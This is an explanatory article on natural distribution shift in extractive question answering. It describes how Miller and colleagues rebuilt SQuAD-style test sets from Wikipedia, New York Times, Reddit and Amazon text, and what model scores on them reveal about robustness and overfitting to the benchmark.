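# Natural distribution shift in extractive question answering: new test sets built the SQuAD way

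## Extractive question answering, SQuAD and its scores

Extractive question answering is the task of answering a question about a passage by copying a span, an unbroken run of words, from it. From 2016 the best-known test of this skill was the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and research groups competed for years to raise their scores on it. Miller, Krauth and two colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, examined whether models would score as well on other text in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020). They repeated SQuAD's data collection on new Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews, then ran more than 100 existing models on the new questions.

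A New York Times passage from the new test sets shows what the task involves. The writer recalls a neighborhood of Irish and Italian families where the writer's own family, almost big enough for a baseball team, counted as small, while the Flynns could field an entire football lineup. The passage then turns to Robert F. Kennedy, who had 11 kids and was the seventh of nine. One question asks how many kids Kennedy had, and the answer is the span "11". A system that had learned only that "how many" calls for a number would still have to choose between 11 and nine. Another question asks which sport the writer's family could fill a team for. The answer is "baseball", but "football" appears nearby and is a plausible wrong answer.

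The system must choose its answer from all the spans in the passage, without a list of options. A 100-word passage contains 5,050 spans (100 of one word, 99 of two words, and so on). Because the answer is a span, a program can score it by comparing words, which is much harder to do fairly when answers are free-form prose.

### The dataset and its leaderboard

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built SQuAD from 536 articles drawn at random from the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles ranked highest by PageRank, a measure of how heavily other pages link to a page. They cut the articles into paragraphs. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, wrote up to five questions on each paragraph and highlighted the answers, producing 107,785 question-answer pairs. People who agree about the facts often disagree about where an answer begins and ends, so other crowdworkers supplied at least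 two more answers to each question reserved for testing. The scoring program compares a model's prediction with these human answers, called reference answers.

The dataset has three parts, with no articles shared between them. In version 1.1, the training set has 87,599 questions from 442 articles, the development set has 10,570 from 48, and the test set has 9,533 from 46. The development set is public, including its answers, so that researchers can check their models as they work. Its topics include Super Bowl 50, the Black Death and the chloroplast, as Stanford's online browser of the dataset shows.

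SQuAD's test set is secret. To get an official score, a team uploads its model as runnable code to CodaLab, a platform for reproducible computing. The organizers then run it on the hidden questions and post the result on a public leaderboard. Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang (2017), in *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab*, explained that this protects the integrity of the results and also lets the organizers later rerun a stored model on a new test set to see how well it performs in a new domain. Miller and colleagues did this three years later, using the model weights and settings that each team had originally submitted. Without the CodaLab submissions, they would have had to rebuild many old systems from their papers and could not have been sure that the rebuilt versions matched the originals.

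Even when a test set is hidden, researchers can learn from posted scores which ideas worked on it. After several years of this, the leading models may owe part of their scores to the particular questions in the set. This worry, called adaptive overfitting, is one reason Miller and colleagues modeled their new test sets on SQuAD 1.1 rather than its successor.

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced that successor, SQuAD 2.0. The new version keeps the old questions and adds 53,775 whose answers are not in the passage, and a system has to recognize these and abstain. One paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whale hunting and, a few words later, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The added question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty. A careless system returns the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which the crowdworker who wrote the question intended as a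 decoy. Version 2.0 became the leaderboard's main benchmark, but version 1.1 had been public for longer, so there had been more time for overfitting. Version 1.1 also better suits a study of natural text, because all its questions have answers in the passage and nobody wrote them around a decoy. From here on, "SQuAD" means version 1.1.

### Exact match and F1

SQuAD uses two scores, both from 0 to 100. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of predictions that are identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Before comparing two answers, the official scoring program converts them to lower case and removes punctuation, extra spaces and the words "a", "an" and "the", as shown in Naver's copy of the *Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset*.

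Number the test questions from 1 to N. For question k, let y_k be the model's answer and A_k the set of reference answers. Then

$$\mathrm{EM}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\;\max_{a\in A_k}\;\mathbb{1}[y_k=a]$$

where the indicator 𝟙 is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they do not. For F1, a graded overlap v takes the place of the indicator:

$$\mathrm{F1}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\;\max_{a\in A_k}\;v(y_k,a),\qquad v=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

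Here the precision P is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the prediction, and the recall R is the number of shared words divided by the number in the reference answer. A word that occurs twice in both answers counts twice. If the answers share no words, v is 0.

Rajpurkar and colleagues give "movement of the monsoon trough" and "monsoon trough" as a typical disagreement between people. Suppose the first is the reference answer and the second is the model's prediction. Scoring removes "the", which leaves four words in the reference and two in the prediction. Both predicted words occur in the reference, so P = 2/2 = 1 and R = 2/4 = 0.5, which gives v = (2 × 1 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67. The model scores 67 on F1 and 0 on exact match for this question. If a second crowdworker had marked "the monsoon trough", the prediction would match that answer perfectly, and the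 model would score 100 on both measures because each takes the maximum over the reference answers.

Because each prediction gets its maximum score over the reference answers, an extra reference answer can raise a score but never lower it. A test set with five answers per question would therefore look easier than the same set with three. For a fair comparison with SQuAD, a new test set needs about as many reference answers per question as the original.

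F1 also gives partial credit to wrong answers, because it measures only word overlap. If the reference answer is "19 October 1512" and the model returns "19 October 1517" from elsewhere in the passage, two of the three words match and the model scores 67, the same as for its harmless omission in the monsoon example. Such cases matter less over thousands of questions, and EM and F1 together are more informative than either alone. A model whose F1 is far above its EM is often finding the right part of the passage but choosing a slightly different span from the crowdworkers.

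### The models

The systems on the leaderboard fall into generations that differ mainly in how much text they had been trained on before SQuAD. The first system, from Rajpurkar and colleagues in 2016, was a logistic regression over hand-designed features, such as how many words the question and a candidate sentence share. The neural "attention readers" that soon overtook it learned their own features. They included Match-LSTM, Dynamic Coattention Networks, R-Net and the popular BiDAF, which Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*. BiDAF computes a similarity score for every pairing of a passage word with a question word. It uses the scores in both directions, to find which question words are relevant to each passage word and which passage words are relevant to the question as a whole. For each position in the passage, it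 then estimates the probability that the answer starts there and the probability that it ends there, and it returns the span for which the product of the two is largest. BiDAF had about 2.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and, apart from ready-made word vectors, learned only from SQuAD's training questions.

BERT reversed that proportion. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, first trained a network of up to 340 million parameters on 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, with no questions in sight. They selected 15% of the word pieces at random, hid most of those, and had the network predict the originals from the context on both sides. Only after this pretraining came fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on examples of the task. For SQuAD they added just two new vectors, one for the start of an answer and one for the end.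 If T_i is the network's internal vector for word i and S the start vector, the probability that the answer begins at word i is

$$P_i=\frac{e^{S\cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S\cdot T_j}}$$

and the end works the same way. It is worth keeping in mind that 2.5 billion of those 3.3 billion words came from Wikipedia, the source of SQuAD's passages too. Pretraining exposed BERT to far more language than BiDAF ever saw, but most of it was in the register of an encyclopedia.

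*XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) kept the two-stage method but changed the pretraining. Yang, Dai and colleagues objected that BERT's mask symbol never appears in real tasks, and that BERT predicts the hidden words as if they were independent. Their network predicts words one at a time, in a random order for each training text, so it learns to use context from both sides without masks. On Stanford's leaderboard, F1 rose from 77.3 for BiDAF in November 2016 to 91.8 for a single BERT model in October 2018 and 95.1 for XLNet in May 2019. The BERT and XLNet scores both exceed the 91.2 listed for people. Activity on the leaderboard then declined, and the newest entry for version 1.1 dates from July 2021.

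Current general language models, such as Claude and Gemini, need no fine-tuning for a task like this. They write an answer when given the passage, the question and an instruction. This is called zero-shot use if the prompt contains no worked examples and in-context learning if it contains a few; the model's weights stay the same either way. *SAGE-QA* (2026), for instance, tests Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro zero-shot on 10,000 passage-question pairs from SQuAD 2.0. Their scores are not quite comparable with BERT's, because BERT can only select a span from the passage, whereas a general model can put a correct answer in its own words. The scoring program doesn't count synonyms as matches, so "eleven" for Kennedy's "11" would earn zero on both EM and F1. Scores therefore depend partly on the prompt, and *SAGE-QA* compares several prompts in a pilot before choosing one.

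### Changing the text and attacking the model

SQuAD's own test set is in-distribution for a model trained on SQuAD, because the training and test questions come from the same source by the same procedure. Test data from another source is out-of-distribution. There are two quite different ways to obtain it, and a low score means something different in each case.

Natural distribution shift is a change in test data that comes from using other real text, without altering any examples to cause errors. The simplest case is moving from Wikipedia paragraphs to newspaper articles. The Kennedy passage is ordinary journalism, and the crowdworkers who wrote questions about it were not trying to make models fail.

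An adversarially built test set consists of examples that someone altered, wrote or selected to make models fail. The classic one for SQuAD is AddSent, by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, which appends a distracting sentence to a passage without changing the correct answer. In the Kennedy passage, the added sentence might give the number of kids some other senator had. A person would hardly notice it, but a model that works by matching "how many kids" to the nearest similar phrase could well answer with that number.

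A low score on a test set built to expose a weakness shows that the weakness exists, but not how often users would run into it. Test sets with natural shift give a better idea of how a model will perform in use, at least on text like that in the sample. Experimenters still choose the sources, and may well expect trouble if they pick Reddit over another encyclopedia, but they don't look at a model's answers before deciding which questions to keep.

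Someone who wants to search product reviews or old newspapers may have only the SQuAD leaderboard to choose a model by. They need to know whether a higher SQuAD score means better reading of that other text. The gains might carry over in full, the models might keep their ranking but all score lower, or the ranking might not hold at all, which would mean that years of progress on the leaderboard had been progress on Wikipedia questions and little else. Miller and colleagues found something close to the second outcome. The models largely kept their ranking on all four new test sets, but on Reddit posts and Amazon reviews they lost far more points than people did.

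## Building new test sets that differ only in the source text

If a model scores 90 on SQuAD and 75 on questions about product reviews, the change in text may explain the drop, but so may longer passages, trickier questions, more careless annotators or fewer reference answers. Miller and colleagues wanted to measure the effect of the text alone, so they kept everything else as close to SQuAD's original procedure as they could. They got the code that had produced SQuAD from Rajpurkar and colleagues and repeated SQuAD's two stages for each of four sources, selecting passages and then paying crowdworkers to write and answer questions about them.

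One of the four sources is Wikipedia, which serves as a control. The New Wikipedia set went through the same process as the other three, but its text comes from the same place as SQuAD's. If the copying of SQuAD's process had gone badly wrong, scores would have fallen on New Wikipedia too.

### Choosing the passages

For New Wikipedia, Miller and colleagues drew 48 articles at random from the same list of 10,000 high-PageRank articles that SQuAD's creators used. Sampling from all of Wikipedia would have brought in many obscure articles, which might have caused a drop in scores on their own. They also excluded every article in SQuAD's training and development sets, since models had already seen those. The exclusion did not cover the 46 articles behind the hidden test set, but with about 9,500 articles left on the list, the expected overlap is only about 0.2 articles.

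Because Wikipedia articles keep changing, the new Wikipedia test set uses each article as it stood around June 16, 2016, when SQuAD came out. The other test sets use New York Times articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016, and Amazon reviews from a collection released in 2015. Text from 2019 would have contained names, products and events that did not exist when the older models were built, so a drop in scores would have mixed the effect of passing time with the effect of the source.

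The New York Times articles came from the newspaper's archive service. Miller and colleagues fetched the text through the Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages, and used the same snapshot date as for Wikipedia. They dropped articles in foreign languages. Because the newspaper's paragraphs are much shorter than Wikipedia's, the researchers joined each paragraph to the next one with some probability, which gave them passages of many lengths to sample from. Keeping only paragraphs that were long enough by themselves would have skewed the sample toward the kinds of articles with long paragraphs.

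The Reddit posts came from the Pushshift Reddit Corpus, an archive that covers all of the site's forums. Miller and colleagues kept posts labeled "safe for work" and removed the remaining inappropriate ones by hand. They put each post's title in front of its body because many bodies would make little sense alone. They also deleted Markdown (the asterisks and other symbols that format a post) and replaced every link with the single token LINKREMOVED. A low score on this set is therefore little evidence about how a model handles web addresses or stray symbols, both of which a search tool that runs on raw posts would have to handle.

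The Amazon set took the least preparation. Miller and colleagues sampled reviews from a single category, Home and Kitchen.

The last step for all four sources was to match passage lengths to those in SQuAD. Length affects difficulty because the number of possible answer spans grows roughly with its square. A 200-word passage has 20,100 spans, about four times as many as a 100-word passage. A model could score worse on long reviews simply because they contain more wrong answers.

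SQuAD contains some paragraphs shorter than 500 characters, although Rajpurkar and colleagues wrote that they discarded these. Rajpurkar later told Miller and colleagues that his team had adopted the rule midway through the collection. Applying it from the start would have made the new passages too long, so Miller and colleagues sampled passages until the distribution of lengths in characters matched that of SQuAD's development set. The Reddit and Amazon passages still have somewhat more words for the same number of characters, and all three sets from outside Wikipedia include a few more passages with many sentences.

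### Writing and answering the questions

Miller and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, under SQuAD's original conditions. Workers had to be in the United States or Canada, have completed at least 1,000 tasks, and have an acceptance rate of 97%. Different requirements could have brought in people who write simpler questions or mark answers less carefully. The pay was $9.60 an hour, SQuAD's $9 adjusted for inflation between 2016 and 2019.

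For each paragraph, one worker wrote up to five questions and highlighted the answers, with a recommended time of four minutes. Other workers then supplied at least two more answers to each question. This kept the number of reference answers, which affects both EM and F1, close to SQuAD's.

The workers also used the original screens and instructions, which encourage hard questions in the worker's own words and illustrate good and bad questions with a passage about Beyoncé. One good example is a question about the year Beyoncé gave Michael Jackson a tribute award. The bad examples include a question with ambiguous pronouns, a question in two parts and one whose answer is a list of nine singers. Workers writing questions about product reviews therefore first saw the same encyclopedia-style examples as the people who wrote SQuAD, which helps keep the question style constant across the four sets.

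Miller and colleagues name two departures from the original protocol. One is that they posted their tasks directly on Mechanical Turk. SQuAD's creators had used Daemo, a crowdsourcing platform that recruited workers through Mechanical Turk, but Daemo had since shut down. *Project PIAF* (2020), which describes a French question-answering dataset, reports that Daemo's code was still public but that its development seemed to have stalled. The change probably mattered little, since the workers came from the same marketplace either way.

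The other departure was the size of each task. SQuAD's workers took on whole articles, and the original task screen for the oxygen article reads "Paragraph 1 of 43". At four minutes a paragraph, that is almost three hours. Workers on Mechanical Turk preferred smaller jobs, so Miller and colleagues limited each task to five paragraphs. Someone who has worked through 43 paragraphs on oxygen knows the subject by the end and may ask different questions from someone who has seen only five. It is hard to guess whether those questions would be easier or harder for a model.

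Judging by the published figures, the time for answering also differed. Rajpurkar and colleagues recommended two minutes for five questions, or 24 seconds each, while Miller and colleagues allowed one minute per question. The extra time may have made the additional answers a little more careful.

The New Wikipedia test set gives a rough limit on how much all these changes in procedure could together have lowered scores. Models scored on average 1.5 F1 points lower on it than on SQuAD's test set, compared with 14.0 points lower on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. The changes therefore cannot explain much of the larger drops, unless they lower scores far more on Reddit and Amazon text than on Wikipedia text. New Wikipedia cannot rule that out, but nothing in the protocol makes it likely.

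After the crowdsourcing, Miller and colleagues cleaned the data by SQuAD's rules. They tidied the spaces around answers, discarded malformed answers and removed any document left with fewer than two questions per paragraph on average. The last rule removes texts that workers found little to ask about. It may well have removed rambling Reddit posts more often than Wikipedia articles, but a looser rule for Reddit would not have matched SQuAD's.

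### The finished sets and a check for faulty questions

The four SQuAD-Shifts test sets are close to SQuAD's development and test sets in number of questions but differ much more in number of source texts.

| Set | Source text | Articles, posts or reviews | Questions | Questions per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD development set | Wikipedia | 48 | 10,570 | 220 |
| SQuAD test set | Wikipedia | 46 | 9,533 | 207 |
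| New Wikipedia | Wikipedia, around June 2016 | 48 | 7,938 | 165 |
| New York Times | Articles from 2015 | 797 | 10,065 | 13 |
| Reddit | Posts from January 2016 | 1,969 | 9,803 | 5 |
| Amazon | Home and Kitchen reviews | 1,909 | 9,885 | 5 |

A typical post or review supplied about five questions, roughly what one passage yields, whereas a typical Wikipedia article supplied well over a hundred. Questions about the same article tend to share vocabulary and difficulty. The 7,938 questions in New Wikipedia therefore provide less independent information than the same number drawn from separate articles would, and a few unusually hard articles could shift the average score. A few hard posts or reviews would have less effect on the Reddit and Amazon averages.

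Crowdworkers make mistakes, and they might make more of them with a confusing review than with a clear encyclopedia paragraph. Models would then lose points on Amazon for correct answers that didn't match the crowdworkers' wrong ones. To test this, Miller and colleagues filtered parts of New Wikipedia and Amazon by hand. They automatically accepted questions to which all three annotators had given the same answer, and focused on those where the annotators disagreed. In New Wikipedia they inspected 1,894 questions, deleted 85 as faulty and removed bad reference answers from 444. In Amazon they inspected 1,839, deleted 46 and removed bad answers from 282.

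Average F1 rose by 0.86 points on the filtered New Wikipedia set and fell by 0.09 on the filtered Amazon set, and the models kept their order on both. Scores could fall because filtering removed reference answers as well as unanswerable questions. Removing an unanswerable question tends to raise scores, but removing a reference answer can only lower them or leave them unchanged. If faulty questions had caused the drop on Amazon, filtering should have narrowed the gap between the two sets, but it widened the gap by almost a point.

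The check did not cover every question. The filtered sets hold 5,574 and 6,471 questions, so they lack thousands that nobody deleted as faulty. Questions with full agreement passed automatically, so the missing ones are presumably cases of disagreement that Miller and colleagues did not inspect, which are the most likely to contain errors. The inspection found clear faults in only 2.5% of the doubtful Amazon questions, compared with 4.5% in New Wikipedia, which gives no sign that the reviews produced worse data.

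All four sets are public under a license that permits reuse, as Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "squadshifts"* shows. The card describes the Reddit text as comments, but Miller and colleagues used posts. The public files include the answers, so recent language models tested on SQuAD-Shifts may have been trained on its questions and answers. Systems submitted to the SQuAD leaderboard before 2020 could not have been.

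### Datasets that change several things at once

Testing SQuAD models on existing question-answering datasets would have been much cheaper than building new ones, but the existing datasets differ from SQuAD in far more than their text.

*NewsQA* (Trischler, Wang and colleagues, 2016) resembles a news version of SQuAD, with more than 100,000 questions on CNN articles and spans as answers. But its question writers saw only an article's headline and summary points, and separate workers looked for the answers in the full article, so that the questions would come from curious people who did not yet know the answer. SQuAD workers wrote each question while looking at the sentence that answers it.

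This difference has a large effect. Trischler and colleagues tested a simple rule that picks the sentence sharing the most words with the question, giving rare words more weight. It found the sentence containing the answer for 79.4% of SQuAD questions and 35.4% of NewsQA questions. News articles are longer, so the rule has more sentences to choose from, but it still did much better on SQuAD after the researchers joined SQuAD passages together to a similar length.

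Scores for one model, Match-LSTM, differ just as much. It reached an F1 of 70.0 on SQuAD's development set when its creators trained it on SQuAD, and 49.6 on NewsQA's when Trischler and colleagues trained it on NewsQA. Distribution shift does not explain this 20-point gap, because the model was trained and tested on the same dataset each time. NewsQA was also harder for people, with the same four English speakers scoring 80.7 on SQuAD and 69.4 on NewsQA. On New York Times articles with questions written the SQuAD way, models lost only 3.8 points on average, so a SQuAD model's low score on NewsQA would not by itself show that it handles news text badly. NewsQA's articles come from CNN rather than the New York Times, but the comparison suggests that most of its difficulty comes from its questions and the length of its articles.

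The same problem is worse in the MRQA 2019 shared task, a competition that tested question-answering systems on unfamiliar datasets. *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) converted 18 existing datasets to a common format, used six for training, including NewsQA, and tested systems on the other 12. The held-out sets include exam questions for Chinese high-school students, biomedical experts' questions about research abstracts, and questions that a program generated from templates. Average passage length ranges from 25 tokens (words and punctuation marks) in one set to 792 in another. In a set about movie plots, one group of workers wrote questions from a film's Wikipedia summary and another group answered them from its IMDb summary.

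It would be misleading to attribute the score differences between the held-out sets to their source text. DROP and RelationExtraction both use Wikipedia passages, but DROP concentrates on questions about quantities, while RelationExtraction uses template questions. The competition's winning system scored 61.5 on DROP and 89.0 on RelationExtraction, a difference of 27.5 points, which is larger than the average drop from SQuAD to Amazon reviews.

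MRQA is still a useful test, because people who use a system on new text will usually ask new kinds of questions as well, and a collection of varied datasets comes closer to that situation than SQuAD-Shifts does. But developers can't tell from it why a score fell. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) compares over 350 models by their average score on 15 datasets, four from SQuAD-Shifts and 11 from the MRQA collection. Such an average is a broad measure of how well models handle unfamiliar data, but it doesn't show how much of a drop is due to the text.

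### What the control leaves open

Miller and colleagues attribute the drops "purely to changes in the source text". This is fair as a description of the procedure, since the instructions, pay and software were the same for all four sets. But the source text also affects what people ask, and a toaster review invites different questions than an article on the Black Death. Part of the drop on Amazon could come from the reviews themselves and part from the questions they lead people to write.

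There is evidence that the source text affects what kinds of questions people write. Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, had crowdworkers use the same protocol to write multiple-choice questions about passages from seven sources, including children's stories, magazine articles, law-school exams and Wikipedia. Technical passages led to more questions that need logical reasoning, while subjective and argumentative passages led to more questions about the author's attitude or the gist of the whole text.

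Sugawara and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the source had no significant effect on difficulty, which they measured as the gap between human and model accuracy. The gap was widest for the children's stories. This does not necessarily contradict the results on Reddit and Amazon, because the two studies measured different things. The models in the later study had trained on questions from school exams, so Wikipedia was not their training domain, and the workers had instructions to write challenging questions about every source. The finding is evidence against the idea that some kinds of text are inherently hard to answer questions about, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when a model trained on one kind of text is tested on another.

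For reviews in particular, the SQuAD protocol probably steers workers away from much of what shoppers want to know, because it asks for short, definite answers. *SubjQA* (Bjerva, Bhutani and colleagues, 2020) is a dataset of questions about customer reviews. Workers wrote the questions from opinions in the reviews, such as "good writing". The answers average about seven words, against two or three in SQuAD, and 73% of the questions ask for an opinion. That share is high because workers started from opinions. The paper cites an earlier estimate that about 20% of product queries are subjective, which is still many questions like "Is it quiet enough for a small kitchen?" A model's score on the Amazon set mainly measures how well it finds facts in reviews, and may be a poor guide to how it handles opinions.

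One approach is to keep the questions fixed and change only the passage. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) did this in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, using Wikipedia's revision histories. They took questions from SQuAD and five other datasets, found later human edits of each passage that kept the answer, and measured how much each edited version differed from the text in a model's training data. The eight language models they tested, all open and with at most 13 billion parameters, generally became less accurate as the difference grew. Human accuracy showed no consistent decline.

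This design has its own weaknesses. Wu and colleagues grouped the edited passages by similarity and compared average accuracy between groups, but different groups can contain different questions, so some of the decline may come from differences in the questions. More importantly, an edited Wikipedia article is still a Wikipedia article, so this design can't test a change of genre, such as from encyclopedia entries to product reviews. A question about the Black Death has no counterpart in reviews from the Home and Kitchen category. To study a change of genre, researchers need new questions, and the best they can do is collect them in the same way as the original ones.

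The samples are also narrower than their names suggest. "Amazon" covers one product category, and results can vary a lot between categories. When Bjerva and colleagues trained BERT on each of their review domains, it scored about 80 F1 on subjective questions about movies and books but 67 to 73 on those about groceries and electronics. "Reddit" covers one month of posts, including that month's news and games, and "New York Times" covers one year of one newspaper with its own house style. Matching the passages to SQuAD's lengths narrows the samples further, because SQuAD's passages average 137 tokens, so almost no two-line reviews or posts can appear. On short book reviews, the drop could be well above or below the 17.4 points that models lost on longer reviews of kitchen goods.

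## What the new Wikipedia set shows about overfitting to the benchmark

BERT-Large Baseline, a standard BERT system on the leaderboard, scores 92.7 F1 on SQuAD's test set, 90.8 on New Wikipedia and 90.6 on the New York Times set. It loses almost as much on new questions about Wikipedia text as on questions about newspaper text, so the two-point drop on the New York Times set can't all be attributed to newspaper text. Researchers therefore need a score on a new test set from the original source before they interpret scores on any other set.

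### Three parts of a score difference

Think of SQuAD's test set S as a sample from a distribution D, which covers all the questions that SQuAD's procedure could have produced from Wikipedia. A new test set S′ is a sample from a distribution D′, which may or may not be the same. Write F with subscript S for a model's score on S, and F with subscript D for its average score over all of D. Miller and colleagues state the split in terms of losses, but with scores a positive number simply means points lost. Adding and subtracting the scores on D and D′ gives

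$$F_S-F_{S'}=\underbrace{(F_S-F_D)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}}+\underbrace{(F_D-F_{D'})}_{\text{distribution gap}}+\underbrace{(F_{D'}-F_{S'})}_{\text{generalization gap}}$$

The adaptivity gap is the amount by which adaptive overfitting inflates the score on S. The distribution gap is the effect of moving to different questions or text. The generalization gap is the random error from sampling S′. It is usually small because nobody used S′ to choose a model, and on New Wikipedia the 95% confidence intervals average ±0.6 F1. Those intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat every question as an independent draw even though the questions come from only 48 articles.

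SQuAD's test set and New Wikipedia have similar distributions (D and D′), so the difference in scores between them mostly reflects the adaptivity gap, plus the effect of any accidental change in procedure. Comparing New Wikipedia with the Amazon set removes the adaptivity gap, because no developer had seen either set. Average scores are about 15.9 points lower on Amazon reviews than on New Wikipedia, 12.5 points lower on Reddit and only 2.3 points lower on the New York Times.

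When a single model scores lower on New Wikipedia than on SQuAD, the drop could come from adaptation to the benchmark or from a slight change in the questions. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) faced the same problem in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, when they rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-classification benchmarks. They scored many models from different years, because adaptation should build up over time, while a change in the data affects old and new models alike.

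### The scores on New Wikipedia

In a plot of each model's New Wikipedia score against its SQuAD score, the New Wikipedia scores would level off as SQuAD scores rise if the later gains came from adapting to the SQuAD test set. The highest SQuAD scores mostly belong to later systems, whose developers had the most earlier results to learn from, so those systems would fall furthest below the early trend.

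Miller and colleagues found that models' F1 scores on the new Wikipedia set rise linearly with their SQuAD scores. The line has a slope of 0.92 and accounts for 99% of the variation in the new scores (R² = 0.99). F1 falls by 1.5 points on average, and 95% of the models score within 2.7 points of their SQuAD F1. XLNet comes first on both sets. Exact match falls further, by 4.6 points on average, but it also follows a straight line.

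The slope of 0.92 is below 1, so a ten-point gain on SQuAD corresponds to a gain of about nine points on New Wikipedia. Recht and colleagues found the opposite for image models, where later models had a larger lead on the new test sets than on the old ones. The scores of individual SQuAD models also show that higher-scoring models tend to lose more points on the new set (losses are rounded separately, so they can be off by 0.1 from the gaps between the scores shown).

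| Model | SQuAD test F1 | New Wikipedia F1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 2.7 |
| SpanBERT | 94.6 | 92.3 | 2.3 |
| BERT-Large Baseline | 92.7 | 90.8 | 1.9 |
| BiDAF + Self Attention + ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 | 2.1 |
| AllenNLP BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 0.7 |
| Iterative Co-Attention Network | 76.8 | 76.8 | 0.0 |
| OTF spelling | 72.0 | 72.5 | −0.5 |
| RQA+IDR | 71.4 | 67.6 | 3.8 |

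The best models lose two to three points, while many weak ones lose almost nothing. The contrast is sharper when measured by how far each model falls short of a perfect score. XLNet's shortfall grows from 4.9 points on SQuAD to 7.7 on New Wikipedia, an increase of more than half, while BiDAF's grows by only 3%. Some models, such as RQA+IDR, are exceptions, and individual losses are noisy. Two BERT Large submissions that both score 91.3 on SQuAD lose 0.5 and 1.6 points. But across a hundred models, the tendency for stronger models to lose more is hard to dismiss as noise.

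### Three explanations for the tilt

Slight overfitting would produce this pattern, since the later and better models lose more. The main evidence against overfitting is that people, who had no leaderboard to adapt to, also lost 2.7 points on New Wikipedia. It also counts against overfitting that the trend doesn't flatten at the top and that RQA+IDR, which nobody would have selected for its test score, lost 3.8 points.

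Another possible explanation is that New Wikipedia has noisier reference answers, which would cap the best scores. Suppose a share e of its questions have reference answers that no sensible prediction matches. A model that would otherwise score F then scores (1 − e)F. For XLNet to lose 2.7 points, e would have to be about 2.8%. BiDAF would then lose 2.2 points, but it loses only 0.7. Noisier answers can explain both drops only if the faulty answers belong mostly to questions that weak models get wrong anyway.

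That is plausible, because ambiguous questions tend to be hard. Miller and colleagues found that models lost proportionally less on questions where the annotators agreed. The large drop in exact match is also consistent with this explanation, since small disagreements about a span lower exact match more than F1. Filtering New Wikipedia by hand recovered 0.86 points, more than half of the 1.5-point difference. However, nobody filtered SQuAD's own test set the same way, and doing so would probably have raised its scores too.

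The third explanation is that the questions differ slightly. Miller and colleagues labeled 192 questions from each set by hand and judged 3.6% ambiguous in New Wikipedia and 1.6% in SQuAD's development set, or about seven questions against three. Fewer New Wikipedia questions differed in sentence structure from the answer sentence (53.6% against 62.5%). More ambiguity would limit the best models' scores, while wording closer to the passage would help the weakest models, and together these effects would change the slope of the line. The samples are too small to establish this, but some mixture of noisier answers and slightly different questions seems the most likely cause.

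The line's slope is 0.92, so a little overfitting remains possible and "no evidence" is a slightly strong summary. But from BiDAF to XLNet, F1 rose by 17.9 points on SQuAD and by 15.8 on New Wikipedia. Even if overfitting caused the whole difference, almost nine-tenths of the leaderboard progress carried over to new questions.

### The development set as a second check

SQuAD's development set provides a check for overfitting that doesn't depend on the new data. It comes from the same collection as the hidden test set, so there is no distribution gap between them. Developers could score a model on the development set as often as they liked. If repeated use inflates scores, development scores should rise above test scores.

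The models show little overfitting to SQuAD. The line relating their SQuAD scores to their New Wikipedia scores has a slope of 0.97, and all but three models lie close to it. The exceptions are two versions of Common-sense Governed BERT-123 and one model called XLNet-123++, which their developers had trained directly on the development set. Readers can therefore use the plot to spot a model that has learned the answers. On New Wikipedia, XLNet-123++ scores 92.3 and the related XLNet-123 scores 92.2, so the extra training barely helped on new questions.

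### Why repeated use did so little damage

Statistical theory allows for much more overfitting than this. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) starts from two standard results for k models and n test examples. If developers choose the models without looking at the test set, the largest error in the scores is on the order of √(log k / n). If they adapt the models to earlier test scores, it can be on the order of √(k / n). For 100 models and SQuAD's 9,533 test questions, these errors are about 2 and 10 points, ignoring constants.

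They explain the gap between theory and practice by the similarity between models. Overfitting requires a model that scores well on one particular test set by luck, and a hundred different models are more likely to include one than a single model is to be one. If the hundred models all succeed and fail on the same examples, the chance is little higher than with a single model.

Mania and colleagues measured how often two models agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong on an image. Two models that are each right 75% of the time, with independent errors, would agree on 0.75² + 0.25² ≈ 63% of images. Across all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet models, agreement averaged 85%, compared with the 62% expected if errors were independent. They calculated that this extra agreement lets researchers test about four times as many models before the scores become unreliable, and far more under a stronger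 assumption about how the errors arise.

Mania and colleagues measured model similarity only on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and they leave open whether models for other tasks are as similar. Miller and colleagues cite similarity as an explanation but report no similarity figures for SQuAD. The explanation is plausible for SQuAD, since many leaderboard entries are variants of BiDAF or BERT. Mania and colleagues also mention evidence that overfitting is harder when there are more possible answers. This might also limit overfitting on SQuAD, where each passage has thousands of possible spans.

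### Test questions in the training data

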